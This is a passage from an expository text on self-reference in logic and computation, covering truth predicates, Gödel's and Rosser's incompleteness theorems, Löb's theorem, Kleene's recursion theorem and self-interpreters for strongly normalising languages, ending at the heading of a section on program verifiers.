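PA can define truth for restricted parts of its own language. A program can evaluate any sentence without quantifiers, such as "2 + 2 = 4 and not 3 = 5", so PA can define truth for these sentences. To cover sentences with one more block of quantifiers, the truth predicate must contain one more block too. For each n, PA has a truth predicate for the sentences that begin with at most n alternating blocks of quantifiers and have none elsewhere. A predicate built this way for all sentences would have to contain infinitely many quantifiers, but a formula is finite. The liar sentence for the nth predicate is too complex for that predicate to cover.

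A theory stronger than PA can have a truth predicate for the language of PA. One such theory adds to PA a new symbol Tr, axioms for how the truth of a sentence depends on the truth of its parts, and induction for formulas that contain Tr. It has no truth predicate for its own language, which includes Tr. By induction on the length of proofs, the theory proves that every theorem of PA is true. It also proves that 0 = 1 is not true, so it proves Con(PA). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* describes results that match theories of truth with other theories of equal strength, which show how much richer a theory must be to define truth for another theory.

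The consistency proof depends on the axioms about parts of sentences. If we add only the equivalences "Tr(⌜H⌝) if and only if H" for sentences H of PA, along with the extra induction, the new theory proves no new sentences of arithmetic. Each proof uses only finitely many of these equivalences, so one of PA's own restricted truth predicates can replace Tr throughout.

In 1975 Saul Kripke proposed a partial truth predicate, which applies to sentences containing the predicate itself but leaves some sentences without a truth value. At the start, the predicate has no value for any sentence. Since 0 = 0 is true by calculation, Tr(⌜0 = 0⌝) becomes true at the next stage, and Tr(⌜Tr(⌜0 = 0⌝)⌝) becomes true at the stage after that. Later stages never revise these values, so the process, if continued far enough past the finite stages, reaches a stage that adds nothing new. At that stage, H and Tr(⌜H⌝)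 have the same status for every sentence H, and the liar sentence still has no value.

In terms of Lawvere's theorem, B now has three members: true, false and no value. Negation swaps true and false but leaves "no value" where it is, so negation has a fixed point and the contradiction disappears. But consider the operation that sends true to false and sends both other members to true. It has no fixed point, and Yanofsky uses it to analyse a stronger liar paradox, about a sentence that calls itself false or meaningless. Kripke's language therefore cannot express "not true" in the sense that includes sentences without a value. (Some later work on agents that reason about themselves replaces truth values with probabilities.)

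### The first incompleteness theorem

When a program can recognise the axioms of T, provability in T, unlike truth, has an obvious formula in the language of T, the standard provability predicate Pr(y). The diagonal lemma, applied to "not Pr(y)", gives the Gödel sentence G, which T proves equivalent to "not Pr(⌜G⌝)". Whether G is undecided depends on condition 3, that T proves Pr(⌜H⌝) if and only if it proves H.

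Whenever T proves H, it also proves Pr(⌜H⌝), because some number codes the proof and T can check that number by calculation. So a consistent T does not prove G, since if it did, it would also prove Pr(⌜G⌝) and thereby refute G.

The other direction, that T proves Pr(⌜H⌝) only if it proves H, can fail even when T is consistent. Let T be PA + not-Con(PA), which adds to PA the axiom that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. If PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA), so T is also consistent and does not prove 0 = 1. But T proves that every proof in PA is also a proof in T, so it proves Pr(⌜0 = 1⌝), where Pr is T's provability predicate.

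T proves that 0 = 1 is provable and that every sentence follows from 0 = 1, so it proves Pr(⌜H⌝) for every sentence H. In particular, T proves Pr(⌜G⌝) and therefore refutes its own Gödel sentence G. No contradiction arises, because T does not prove of any particular number that it codes a proof of 0 = 1. For each n, T proves that n does not code such a proof.

We can exclude this example by assuming that T is Σ1-sound, which is a stronger assumption than consistency. It means that every Σ1 sentence T proves is true. A Σ1 sentence has the form "some number has the property P", where a program can check whether any given number has P. Since Pr(⌜H⌝) is a Σ1 sentence, a Σ1-sound T proves it only if H has a proof, so condition 3 holds. Higuchi uses this assumption to show that T does not refute G. If PA is consistent, PA + not-Con(PA) is not Σ1-sound, because its added axiom is a false Σ1 sentence.

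Rosser kept the assumption of consistency and changed the formula. His predicate holds of a sentence if some number p codes a proof of it and no smaller number codes a proof of its negation. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence R that T proves equivalent to the claim that the predicate fails for R. *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (2024) paraphrases R as "For every proof of me there exists a shorter disproof", where "shorter" means having a smaller code.

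Suppose that T is consistent and proves R, and let p code the proof. Then no number codes a proof of "not R", and T proves this for each of the finitely many numbers below p. So T proves that Rosser's predicate holds of R, and hence that R is false, which contradicts the consistency of T. Now suppose that T is consistent and refutes R, and let q code the refutation. Then no number codes a proof of R, and T proves this for each number up to q. So T proves that any proof of R would have a code larger than q and would come after the refutation. T therefore proves that Rosser's predicate fails for R, and hence proves R, which again contradicts its consistency. So if T is consistent, it neither proves nor refutes R.

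Rosser's predicate need not satisfy condition 3, because the argument does not establish what T proves about the predicate for undecided sentences. If T is consistent, however, it proves that the predicate holds for each provable sentence and fails for each refutable one. This is enough for Lawvere's purpose, because the proof of result 3.3 uses condition 3 only under the assumption that no sentence is undecided.

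Lawvere's appendix gives a condition that covers this case without Γ. Every formula φ must have a constant c such that sat(c, a) and φ(a) are the same point of 2 whenever both belong to a chosen set of points that includes *true* and *false*. If T is complete, *true* and *false* are the only points, so sat defines satisfaction and T is inconsistent. Let sat(c, a) be the statement that Rosser's predicate holds of the sentence formed by substituting a into the formula with code c. Then sat meets the condition whenever T is consistent. The standard predicate does not meet it in PA + not-Con(PA), because that theory proves Pr(⌜0 = 1⌝) but refutes 0 = 1.

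We can also keep condition 3 by replacing the standard predicate with another formula. Let T be a consistent extension of PA whose axioms a program can list. According to *Some observations on the FGH theorem* (2021), Ehrenfeucht and Feferman proved that for every set of numbers a program can list, there is a formula that T proves for exactly the numbers in that set. The codes of T's theorems form such a set, so some formula satisfies condition 3 even when T is PA + not-Con(PA), and result 3.3 applies.

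*On the Notions of Rudimentarity, Primitive Recursivity and Representability of Functions* (2019) shows that no formula can meet the stronger condition of being provable in Q for every theorem of Q and refutable in Q for every other sentence. If such a formula existed, a program could decide whether Q proves a given sentence by searching in parallel for a proof and a refutation of the formula for that sentence. Alonzo Church showed that no program can decide this.

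Condition 3 also explains why the first theorem requires a theory whose axioms a program can recognise. The set of all true sentences of arithmetic is consistent and complete, but result 3.3 does not apply to it. A formula that satisfied condition 3 for this theory would define arithmetical truth, and by Tarski's theorem no such formula exists.

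## What the second incompleteness theorem needs beyond a fixed point

The second incompleteness theorem bears on self-verification more directly than the first, but, as Lawvere suspected and Higuchi notes, proving it takes more than the fixed-point theorem. Compared with the standard provability predicate, Pr, Rosser's predicate also requires that no disproof come before the proof. If PA is Σ1-sound, then PA proves Pr(⌜H⌝) exactly when it proves H, and the same is true of Rosser's predicate, so both satisfy the hypothesis of Lawvere's incompleteness result. Yet PA proves that Rosser's predicate fails for 0 = 1 and does not prove this for Pr. So no argument that uses only this hypothesis can establish the second theorem. A proof must also use what the theory can prove about its own provability predicate.

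### The derivability conditions

From here on, T is PA or an extension of PA whose axioms a program can recognise, and □H abbreviates Pr(⌜H⌝). The derivability conditions are that, for all sentences H and K:

- D1: if T proves H, then T proves □H.
- D2: T proves □(H → K) → (□H → □K).
- D3: T proves □H → □□H.

David Hilbert and Paul Bernays published the first list of such conditions in 1939, and Martin Löb reduced it to this form in 1955.

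D1 holds because T can check any particular proof by calculation. D2 relies on the fact that a proof of H → K, followed by a proof of H and then the line K, is a proof of K. T has to prove this for all codes of proofs, not just for particular ones.

D3 is D1 carried out inside T, so T must prove that whenever a number codes a proof of H, some other number codes a proof of that fact. The argument is by induction on the steps of the calculation that checks the first proof, and it takes up most of a fully detailed proof of the second theorem. A theory too weak for such general arguments can escape the theorem, as do Dan Willard's theories, which assert their own consistency.

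### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem is that if T proves □H → H, then T proves H. The proof starts from a sentence L equivalent to "if L is provable, then H".

| Step | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → H) | fixed point: the diagonal lemma for "Pr(y) → H" |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → H)) | D1, from step 1 |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → H) | D2, from step 2 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □H) | D2, from step 3 |
| 5 | □L → □□L | D3 |
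| 6 | □L → □H | steps 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □L → H | step 6 and the assumption □H → H |
| 8 | L | steps 1 and 7 |
| 9 | □L | D1, from step 8 |
| 10 | H | steps 7 and 9 |

Only step 1 constructs a self-referential sentence. Steps 2 to 5 and step 9 use the derivability conditions, and the remaining steps are propositional logic.

If T had a truth predicate, we could use it in place of Pr. It would satisfy all three conditions, and the assumption □H → H would hold for every H. T would then prove every sentence, which gives another proof of Tarski's theorem.

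Löb was answering Leon Henkin's 1952 question of whether a sentence K that is equivalent to its own provability is provable. The Gödel sentence, by contrast, is equivalent to its own unprovability. T proves □K → K, so by Löb's theorem T proves K, even though the equivalence alone might seem to leave open whether K is true.

Ikeda finds a second fixed-point argument in the steps after the first. The argument uses the category whose objects are sentences, with a map from K to M whenever T proves K → M. In this category, □(K → M) plays a role like that of the exponential M^K, the object that collects the maps from K to M. If K is □L, then steps 1 to 3 and their converses make K equivalent to □(K → H). This equivalence satisfies Ikeda's version of the representation hypothesis. The diagonal argument then turns a map from □H to H into a proof of H.

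Ikeda concedes that this second use is elementary modal logic here, because the category has at most one map between any two sentences. Russell's paradox has the same two stages. The first constructs the set R, which gives a sentence equivalent to its own negation, and the second derives a contradiction from that equivalence.

### The second theorem and self-trust

To derive the second theorem, let H be 0 = 1. T refutes 0 = 1, so the sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent in T to "not □(0 = 1)", which is Con(T). By Löb's theorem, if T proves Con(T), then T proves 0 = 1. A consistent T therefore does not prove Con(T).

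An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including Con(T). So among the theories considered here, the ones that prove their own consistency are exactly the inconsistent ones, and a proof of Con(T) in T would be a reason to reject T. PA + not-Con(PA) refutes its own consistency, though it is consistent if PA is, so the theorem does not imply that a consistent T leaves Con(T) undecided.

T can also prove Löb's theorem about itself. For every H, it proves

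□(□H → H) → □H

which logicians call the Gödel–Löb axiom. The derivation applies Löb's theorem to the axiom itself. Call the axiom M and, reasoning in T, assume □M and □(□H → H). By D3, □□(□H → H). From this and □M, D2 gives □□H. From □□H and □(□H → H), D2 gives □H. So T proves □M → M, and by Löb's theorem it proves M. When H is 0 = 1, M states that if T proves Con(T), then T is inconsistent.

The sentence □H → H expresses a form of self-trust, namely that if T proves H, then H is true. By Löb's theorem, T proves this sentence only if it already proves H. So if H is an open conjecture, we can't show in T that any proof of H in T would be reliable and leave finding a proof for later, because showing this in T is already enough to prove H in T.

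The obstacle is the reference to unspecified proofs. For each particular number n, T does prove "if n codes a proof of H, then H". If n does code such a proof, T proves H by that proof. If not, T shows by calculation that the condition is false. What T generally cannot prove is the single sentence that covers all n at once. (Sergei Artemov's account of consistency as a series of statements relies on a similar difference.)

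Another theory can prove the sentences of the form "if T proves H, then H" that T cannot. For example, the theory that extends PA with axioms and induction for a truth predicate proves that every theorem of PA is true, and therefore proves "if PA proves H, then H" for every arithmetical sentence H. Löb's theorem also applies to this larger theory, so the theory cannot prove all the corresponding sentences about itself.

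### Consistency statements that a theory can prove

The second theorem concerns Con(T) written with the standard provability predicate, so it depends on how we express provability. Ikeda calls this dependence the problem of intensionality and contrasts it with the first theorem, whose statement involves no such choice.

If we write Con(T) with Rosser's predicate instead, every consistent T proves the resulting sentence. Let q be the smallest code of a proof of 0 ≠ 1. By definition, Rosser's predicate holds of 0 = 1 only if some number below q codes a proof of 0 = 1. T can prove that none does, because there are only finitely many numbers to check.

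Rosser's predicate satisfies D1 for a consistent T, so by the second theorem it must violate D2 or D3. Toshiyasu Arai showed in 1990 that some versions satisfy D2 and others satisfy D3, depending on how the coding orders proofs. D2 can fail because H → K and H might each have a proof with no earlier disproof, while K has a disproof that comes before any proof. This never happens if T is consistent, but T may be unable to rule it out.

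In 1960 Solomon Feferman kept the usual definition of a proof and changed the description of the axioms. In one version of the construction for PA, x counts as an axiom if two conditions hold:

1. x codes an axiom of PA.
2. No contradiction follows from the axioms of PA with codes up to x.

If PA is consistent, the second condition excludes nothing, so the description fits exactly the axioms of PA. PA can prove this for each axiom separately, because it proves that each finite set of its axioms is consistent. A contradiction from finitely many axioms would have a proof whose formulas all have limited complexity, and one of PA's restricted truth predicates covers them. But PA cannot prove a single sentence stating this for all axioms, because that sentence would imply Con(PA).

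With this description, PA easily proves that no contradiction follows from the axioms. Suppose there were a proof of 0 = 1, and let x be the largest code of an axiom in it. By the second condition, no contradiction follows from the axioms up to x. But the proof uses no others, so there is no such proof. (If it used no axioms at all, logic alone would be inconsistent, which PA can refute.)

Feferman's predicate satisfies D1 and D2, so it violates D3. The usual proof of D3 requires that a program can confirm that a sentence is provable by checking a proof. Under Feferman's description, the program would also have to confirm that no contradiction follows from certain axioms, which is a claim about infinitely many possible proofs. Feferman showed that the second theorem holds whenever a Σ1 formula describes the axioms and the rest of the definition is standard.

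The argument for reading these sentences as statements of consistency is that both predicates are accurate. If PA is consistent, each predicate holds of exactly the theorems of PA, and PA proves that it holds of each theorem. The first theorem requires little more than this of a provability predicate. Anyone who also requires D2 and D3 needs a reason other than that the second theorem would fail without them. A cautious mathematician might even work as Feferman's predicate describes, dropping the first axiom that produces a contradiction and every axiom after it.

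The objection is that we must know PA is consistent before we can know the predicates are accurate. Suppose T could prove that Rosser's predicate agrees with Pr on every sentence. T already proves that Rosser's predicate fails for 0 = 1, so it would then prove Con(T). By the second theorem, a consistent T therefore cannot prove the agreement. The same reasoning applies to Feferman's predicate.

Another weakness of Rosser's version is that, given q, it states only that no number below q codes a proof of 0 = 1. Formalizing consistency instead as the claim that Rosser's predicate never holds of both a sentence and its negation doesn't help, because PA proves that claim even about an inconsistent set of axioms. The claim follows from the predicate's definition alone, since whichever of the two proofs has the smaller code disqualifies the other.

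The objections are decisive for self-verification. Someone who doubts that T is consistent wants to know whether T's actual proofs can end in a contradiction. A proof of the Rosser or Feferman sentence settles this only for someone who already accepts that T is consistent. These sentences do show that "no consistent theory can prove its own consistency" is not a precise theorem until we say how the theory expresses provability.

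### Categorical proofs of the second theorem

A categorical proof has to include the relation between formulas and their codes as part of the structure. André Joyal lectured on such an approach in 1973 and circulated notes, but the work was unpublished until van Dijk and Gietelink Oldenziel wrote it out in *Gödel's Incompleteness after Joyal* (2020).

Joyal used arithmetic universes, which are categories with finite products, subobjects defined by equations, disjoint sums, quotients by equivalence relations, and an object of finite lists for each object. Lists provide the natural numbers and definitions by recursion. This structure is enough to construct, inside any arithmetic universe, a copy of the simplest one, which has only the objects and maps that the definition forces it to have.

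Let U be this simplest universe and U′ the copy inside it. The sentences of U are the subobjects of 1, with 1 itself as *true* and the empty subobject 0 as *false*. Each sentence A has a formal counterpart A′ in U′. The proofs of A′ are the maps in U′ from the formal 1 to A′, and □A is the object in U that collects them. The assignment of A′ to A does the work of Gödel numbering. The second theorem then has a short proof:

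1. The natural numbers list all the formulas of U′ with one free variable. Cantor's construction applied to this list gives a sentence G of U that holds exactly when G′ is the formal *false*.
2. For every sentence A, there is a map from A to □A. So if G holds, then G′ is also the formal *true*.
3. Therefore, if G holds, the formal *true* and *false* coincide and U′ is inconsistent. Conversely, if they coincide, then G′ is the formal *false* and G holds. So G is equivalent to the inconsistency of U′.
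4. Suppose that U proves the consistency of U′, so that G is *false*. Then G′ is the formal *false*, and by step 1 G is *true*. So U is inconsistent.

Step 1 is the diagonal argument. Step 2 supplies what Lawvere's theorem lacks, but it looks suspicious because PA does not prove A → □A for every sentence A. If it did, PA would prove Con(PA) → □Con(PA). By the Gödel–Löb axiom, PA also proves Con(PA) → ¬□Con(PA), so it would refute Con(PA).

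Van Dijk and Gietelink Oldenziel explain that U avoids this problem because no sentence of U states its consistency. Such a sentence would need negation, and U can express consistency only as an implication between two sentences. The theory in *Categorical structure in coherent theory of arithmetic* (2023) also lacks negation and cannot directly formalize its own consistency. The sentences of U resemble the Σ1 sentences of arithmetic, for which PA does prove A → □A. D3 is usually derived from this fact, because □H is itself a Σ1 sentence.

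Van Dijk and Gietelink Oldenziel also sketch a proof of Löb's theorem for U. The map from A to □A gives D1 and D3, and composing maps in U′ gives D2. Because U is not cartesian closed, it has no general object to represent an implication, so they have to reinterpret the nested implications in Löb's proof.

In a 2023 dissertation, Sridhar Ramesh isolated the structure that such proofs need, under the name of geminal categories. A geminal category contains an internal category, a functor that sends each object to its code there, and a way to pass from □A to □□A. Ikeda simplified Ramesh's proof that Löb's theorem holds in every such category. It applies a fixed-point theorem for codes twice. The first application produces, for any object A, an object B that is isomorphic to the internal object of maps from B to A. The second uses B to show that every map f from □A to A has a point a of A such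 that

a = f(code of a).

If *A* is a sentence, the existence of *a* means that *A* is provable, which is Löb's theorem. Ikeda also proved a version of the Gödel–Löb axiom for all geminal categories, without assuming that they have exponentials.

The equation for a differs from Lawvere's b = g(b) because f acts on a code. *On the Semantics of Intensionality* (Kavvos, 2016) introduced exposures to describe operations on codes. An exposure is like a functor but need not preserve equality, just as equivalent sentences can have different Gödel numbers. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* adapts Lawvere's theorem to this setting. For an exposure Q, let QA and QY be the objects of codes for A and Y. Suppose the rows of a table from QA × QA to Y represent every map from QA to Y. Then, under certain conditions on Q, every map t from QY to Y has a point y equal to t(code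 of y).

Programmers can read the same equation as a kind of recursion. Kavvos (2017), in *Intensionality, Intensional Recursion, and the Gödel-Löb axiom*, interprets □A as the type of code for programs of type A. Löb's theorem then corresponds to Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem: for every f that turns code of type A into a value of type A, there is a program u that behaves like f applied to u's own source code. Ordinary recursion lets a program call itself, and this kind also lets it inspect its source code. The Gödel–Löb axiom becomes the type of an operator that constructs such programs. Erasing its boxes leaves (A → A) → A, the type of an ordinary fixed-point operator.

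Kavvos's programming language also has a program of type □A → A for every A, which runs a piece of code. By the counterpart of Löb's theorem, every type then contains a program. If we read types as sentences and programs as proofs, the language would prove every sentence. Kavvos accepts this because the language is meant to describe computation, and in languages with unrestricted recursion a program that loops forever can have any type. The language is still consistent in the weaker sense that its rules do not make all programs equal.

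## Programs that interpret themselves: total and partial evaluation

Kavvos's language can interpret its own code because it allows programs that loop forever. If every program in a language halts, the diagonal argument seems to rule out a self-interpreter, and for decades many computer scientists believed that it did.

Suppose the programs of some general-purpose language are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each takes a natural number as input. A program may run forever on some inputs and give no output, so in general it computes a partial function. A total function has an output for every input.

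### Total tables and the universal interpreter

Let the permitted maps be the total computable functions, let A be the natural numbers and let B be {0, 1}. The representation hypothesis then requires a total computable table F whose rows include every total computable function from A to B, but no such table exists. If it did, the function h(n) = 1 − F(n, n) would also be total and computable, because a program can compute F(n, n), which always halts, and subtract the result from 1. Some row k would then equal h, so F(k, k) = h(k) = 1 − F(k, k), which is impossible whether F(k, k) is 0 or 1.

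Unlike Cantor's theorem, this result is about computability, not size. There are only countably many programs, so a table of all the total computable functions from A to B exists in the category of sets, but the proof shows that no program can compute one. Ding and Zhang (2024), in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*, observe that the argument also applies to any smaller class of total functions that can express a step like "add 1", such as the primitive recursive functions. These are roughly the functions that can be computed using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. They have an interpreter that always halts, but the interpreter is not itself primitive recursive.

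A table of all computable functions exists if some entries may be undefined. The universal interpreter U takes two numbers, e and x, and runs program e on input x. If the run ends, U(e, x) is its output. Otherwise U runs forever, and the entry is undefined. Row e of the table is the function that program e computes, so the rows include every computable partial function, and therefore every total one.

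The diagonal argument still produces a program, but it doesn't lead to a contradiction. Let program p take an input n, run program n on n, and output 1 if the result is 0 and 0 if it is any other number. On input p, any output would have to differ from itself, so the program runs forever. In Lawvere's terms, B now has the extra value "no output", which the flip maps to itself. That value is therefore the fixed point, as the liar sentence's missing truth value was in Kripke's construction.

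The halting problem is undecidable because of the difference between the two tables. Suppose there were a total computable function H with H(e, x) = 1 if program e halts on input x and 0 if it does not. We could then fill the gaps in U. Let F(e, x) be U(e, x) if H(e, x) = 1 and the output is 0 or 1, and 0 otherwise. F would be total and computable, and its rows would include every total computable function from A to {0, 1}. No such table exists, so neither does H.

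Higuchi gives a more direct proof. Given H, we could write a program that halts on input n if H(n, n) = 0 and loops forever otherwise. If its number is p, it halts on p exactly when it does not. This program would turn "no output" into an output and every output into "no output". That operation has no fixed point, so the existence of U rules out any program that performs it. Many other questions about what programs compute are undecidable for related reasons.

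A program can confirm that another program halts by running it, but it cannot in general confirm that the other program never halts. If it could, some program k would halt on exactly those inputs n for which program n does not halt on n. Program k would then halt on input k exactly when it does not halt on input k, which is a contradiction.

### Kleene's recursion theorem

Kleene's recursion theorem gets a positive result from the fact that U is undefined on some inputs. For every total computable function f, there is a number e such that programs e and f(e) compute the same partial function, meaning that they halt on the same inputs and give the same outputs there.

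1. For each x, let q(x) be the number of the following program. On input z, it first computes U(x, x). If this gives a number v, it then runs program v on z.
2. If U(x, x) = v, programs q(x) and v therefore compute the same partial function.
3. The function that sends x to f(q(x)) is total and computable. Let b be the number of a program that computes it.
4. Then U(b, b) = f(q(b)).
5. Let e = q(b). By step 2, with b for x, program e computes the same partial function as program f(q(b)), which is program f(e).

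The function q is total even though U(x, x) may have no value, because finding q(x) only requires writing a program, not running it. (Kleene's s-m-n theorem guarantees that a program can build q(x) from x.)

These steps follow Lawvere's proof, with the behaviour of program q(x) as the diagonal entry for x and b as the label of the row. But f may send two programs with the same behaviour to programs with different behaviours, and then it does not define a map from behaviours to behaviours. Kavvos matches Lawvere's theorem with a version of Kleene's *first* recursion theorem, which covers only those f that send programs with the same behaviour to programs with the same behaviour. The steps above also work for other f because they apply f to particular program numbers.

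To get a program that outputs its own number, let c(n) be the number of a program that ignores its input and outputs n. Kleene's theorem, applied to c, gives a program e that behaves like program c(e), so program e outputs e on every input. It does not need to inspect itself, because it contains the number b, from which it computes c(q(b)). It then runs program c(q(b)), which outputs q(b), and q(b) equals e.

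Programs e and c(e) agree in behaviour but need not have the same text. If f(n) = n + 1, no number satisfies f(e) = e, but the theorem still gives an e for which programs e and e + 1 compute the same partial function.

Programs can print their source text by a similar method. Higuchi illustrates this in Python, and a short program of this kind is:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

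The string s is a template for the whole program. The last line inserts a quoted copy of s at the marker %r and turns %% into a single percent sign. As in Quine's sentence about its own quotation, the program contains a description of part of itself and uses it twice.

According to *Fixed Point Theorems in Computability Theory* (2024), Kleene first found the fixed-point theorem in the lambda calculus and then translated it into computability theory, where its first application was a theory of constructive ordinals.

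Some fixed points are programs that never halt. Let f(e) be the number of a program that runs program e on its input and adds 1 to the result. If a fixed point e halted on an input z, then U(e, z) would equal U(e, z) + 1, which is impossible, so e never halts on any input. A language in which every program halts therefore cannot have a recursion theorem that covers this f.

### A model made of sets of numbers

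Lawvere's original hypothesis can also hold for objects with many points. In a model that Higuchi works out in detail, A and B are both D, the collection of all sets of natural numbers, and the permitted maps are the continuous ones. A map f from D to D is continuous if, for every set b, a number n belongs to f(b) exactly when it belongs to f(u) for some finite subset u of b. Each number in f(b) therefore depends on only finitely many members of b, and enlarging b never removes a number from f(b).

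A set of numbers can act as a program if each number codes an instruction of the form "output n once the input contains every member of u", where u is a finite set. To find the code, first add up 2^i for every i in u and call the sum p. The code is then

(p + n)(p + n + 1)/2 + n.

Every number codes exactly one instruction. For "always output 4", u is empty, so p = 0 and the code is 4 × 5/2 + 4 = 14. For "output 7 once the input contains 1 and 2", p = 2 + 4 = 6 and the code is 13 × 14/2 + 7 = 98.

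Let E(a, b) be the set of numbers that the instructions in a output when the input is b. If a = {14, 98}, then:

| Input b | E(a, b) |
|---|---|
| empty set | {4} |
| {1} | {4} |
| {1, 2} | {4, 7} |
| all numbers | {4, 7} |

The table E is continuous, and every continuous map f has a row. One such row is the set a of codes for the rules "output n once the input contains every member of u", for each finite set u and each n in f(u). Then E(a, b) contains exactly the numbers that belong to f(u) for some finite subset u of b. By continuity, these are the members of f(b).

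More than one row can represent the same map. The set {14} represents the constant map with value {4}, and so does the infinite set that contains, for each finite set u, the code for "output 4 once the input contains every member of u". Similarly, programs with different texts can compute the same function.

By Lawvere's theorem, every continuous map from D to D has a fixed point. For example, the map that sends b to the set containing 0 and n + 1 for every n in b fixes the set of all numbers. The map that adds 0 to b fixes every set that contains 0, so a map can have more than one fixed point.

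Negation corresponds here to the complement, which sends b to the set of numbers not in b. The complement has no fixed point, so it would refute the theorem if it were a permitted map. But it is not continuous, since adding 5 to the input removes 5 from the output. No instruction can depend on 5 being absent, because no finite part of the input shows that 5 will never appear. Similarly, a program that waits for another program to halt cannot establish by waiting that the other will never halt.

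### Languages in which every program halts

Typed languages restrict programs differently, by giving every expression a type and letting a function accept only inputs of the right type. Some are strongly normalising, which means that evaluating an expression in any order ends in a normal form, an expression with nothing left to evaluate. Such languages exclude the endless loops that would let a language like Kavvos's prove every sentence. Many proof assistants, which are programs that check mathematical proofs, are built on them.

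A self-interpreter is an interpreter written in the language it interprets. *A Study In Meta* (Verkleij, 2021) traces the belief that strongly normalising languages have no self-interpreters to the theorem that no total table is complete. David Turner, for example, wrote that the terminating programs such a language cannot express always include its own interpreter.

In *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier* (2016), Brown and Palsberg wrote a self-interpreter for F-omega, a strongly normalising language, refuting the general belief that no such language could have one. Programs in F-omega can take types as inputs, and the language also has functions from types to types. It extends System F, a smaller language for which Frank Pfenning and Peter Lee had concluded in 1991 that typed self-representation "seems to be impossible", as Brown and Palsberg recalled in *Self-Representation in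 Girard's System U*.

Let ⌜e⌝ be the code of an expression e. If e has type τ, its code has type Exp τ, and the interpreter, unquote, turns ⌜e⌝ back into e. Codes must be in normal form, which prevents using every expression as its own code. Different expressions must have different codes, which prevents using an expression's normal form as its code.

Érdi (2015) explains the paper's simplest coding in a talk, *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*. The expression f(a), a function applied to an input, is not data if evaluation can simplify it. Placing a variable m in front of f gives m(f)(a), which evaluation cannot simplify at that point because m is unknown. The code of f(a) is then the function that takes m and returns m(f)(a). Unquote recovers f(a) by supplying the identity function for m. Longer expressions need m in front of the function at every application.

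Brown and Palsberg also give a richer coding, with a separate marker for each of F-omega's four ways of building expressions. By choosing what to supply for the markers, a program can measure an expression's size, test whether it is in normal form, or interpret it.

To see why the diagonal argument fails, let d be the function that takes x and returns λy. unquote(x)(x), a function that ignores its input y and returns unquote(x)(x). Adding an unused input plays the part of adding 1. Applied to its own code, d would give

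d(⌜d⌝) = λy. d(⌜d⌝).

If v were the normal form of d(⌜d⌝), then v would be the same expression as λy. v, which is longer.

But x must be both the code of a function and an input to that function. If x has type Exp σ, then unquote(x) has type σ, so σ must be the type Exp σ → ρ for some ρ. No type satisfies this equation, because σ would be a proper part of itself. F-omega's more flexible types allow some functions to take themselves as input, but d(⌜d⌝) still has no type, because every typed expression has a normal form and d(⌜d⌝) does not.

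### Which self-interpreters the argument excludes

The diagonal argument does exclude self-interpreters whose codes all have the same type. Bauer (2016), in *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T*, shows this for System T, a strongly normalising language with numbers and primitive recursion. Suppose all codes are numbers, and let u turn the code of any function from numbers to numbers into that function. For any such function M in the language, let N(x) = M(u(x)(x)), and let n be the code of N. Then

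u(n)(n) = N(n) = M(u(n)(n)).

So M has a fixed point, but M could be the function that adds 1, which has none. This is Lawvere's proof applied to the table u(a)(x), in which numbers label both the rows and the columns. Verkleij extends the result to every strongly normalising language that includes the simply typed lambda calculus.

Giving each type its own codes avoids this argument, but Bauer also shows that Brown and Palsberg's definition is weak enough to permit a self-interpreter for almost any total language that can express numbers and pairs, including System T. An expression's code can be a pair containing a number that encodes its text and the expression's value, and the interpreter then returns the value. Bauer admits that this abuses the definition and asks for a better one. In a comment on Bauer's post, András Kovács objects that nothing inside the language guarantees that such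 a pair came from quoting an expression.

Another commenter, Dan Doel, was puzzled that Gödel's second theorem does not rule out Brown and Palsberg's interpreter. Its type, Exp τ → τ for every τ, resembles the self-trust sentences □H → H, which a consistent theory cannot prove for every H. For the simplest coding, Gödel's theorem does not apply because Exp is closer to a truth predicate than to a provability predicate. Any value of type τ gives a value of type Exp τ, the function that ignores its marker and returns the value, and unquote converts it back. Tarski's theorem does not rule this out either, because F-omega has no diagonal lemma for types. For example, if H is a type with no programs, no type L is equivalent to Exp L → H. Such an interpreter therefore does not prove that F-omega is consistent.

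Mogensen (1992), in *Efficient self-interpretation in lambda calculus*, defined a self-reducer separately from a self-interpreter, and Érdi illustrates the difference with sums. Given the text "3 + 5", a self-interpreter returns the sum 3 + 5, which evaluates to 8, whereas a self-reducer returns the text "8". The coding matters for self-reducers too. Verkleij gets a trivial one by letting each code contain the code of the expression's normal form, so the reduction happens during quoting.

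*A Fuelled Self-Reducer for System T via Primrose* (Greg Brown, 2024) outlines Bauer's proof that System T has no self-reducer with ordinary numerical codes. Suppose r is a self-reducer, and let f be any System T function from numbers to numbers. Let d be the function that takes x, builds the code of the expression "the function with code x, applied to x", reduces it with r, decodes the result to get a number, and applies f to that number. If n is the code of d, then d(n) = f(d(n)), which is impossible when f adds 1.

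Ding and Zhang apply a similar argument to F-omega. They consider an interpreter that takes a number encoding an expression, checks the expression's types itself, and returns an error value if the expression is ill-typed, as practical interpreters do with source text. They conclude that F-omega cannot contain both this interpreter and an operation that combines the codes of a function and its input. This does not contradict Brown and Palsberg's result, because their type checking takes place outside the language.

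Greg Brown found that a System T program can reduce System T expressions if it also receives an upper bound on the number of steps. Brown's program takes up 336 kibibytes even in condensed form, and it gives the correct normal form whenever the bound is high enough. Every System T expression has such a bound, but no System T program can compute one from the expression's code. If one could, combining it with Brown's program would give the self-reducer that Bauer proved impossible.

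## When the diagonal argument applies to a program that checks programs

People who check software want to know about many properties besides halting, such as whether a program ever leaks a password or overwrites a file. A verifier is a program that reads another program's code and returns a verdict on whether it has a given property. A *total* verifier halts with a verdict on every program. A *sound* verifier accepts only programs that have the property, and a *complete* verifier accepts every program that has it. For many properties, the diagonal argument shows that a verifier whose only verdicts are "accept" and "reject" cannot be total, sound and complete.

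### A program that does the opposite

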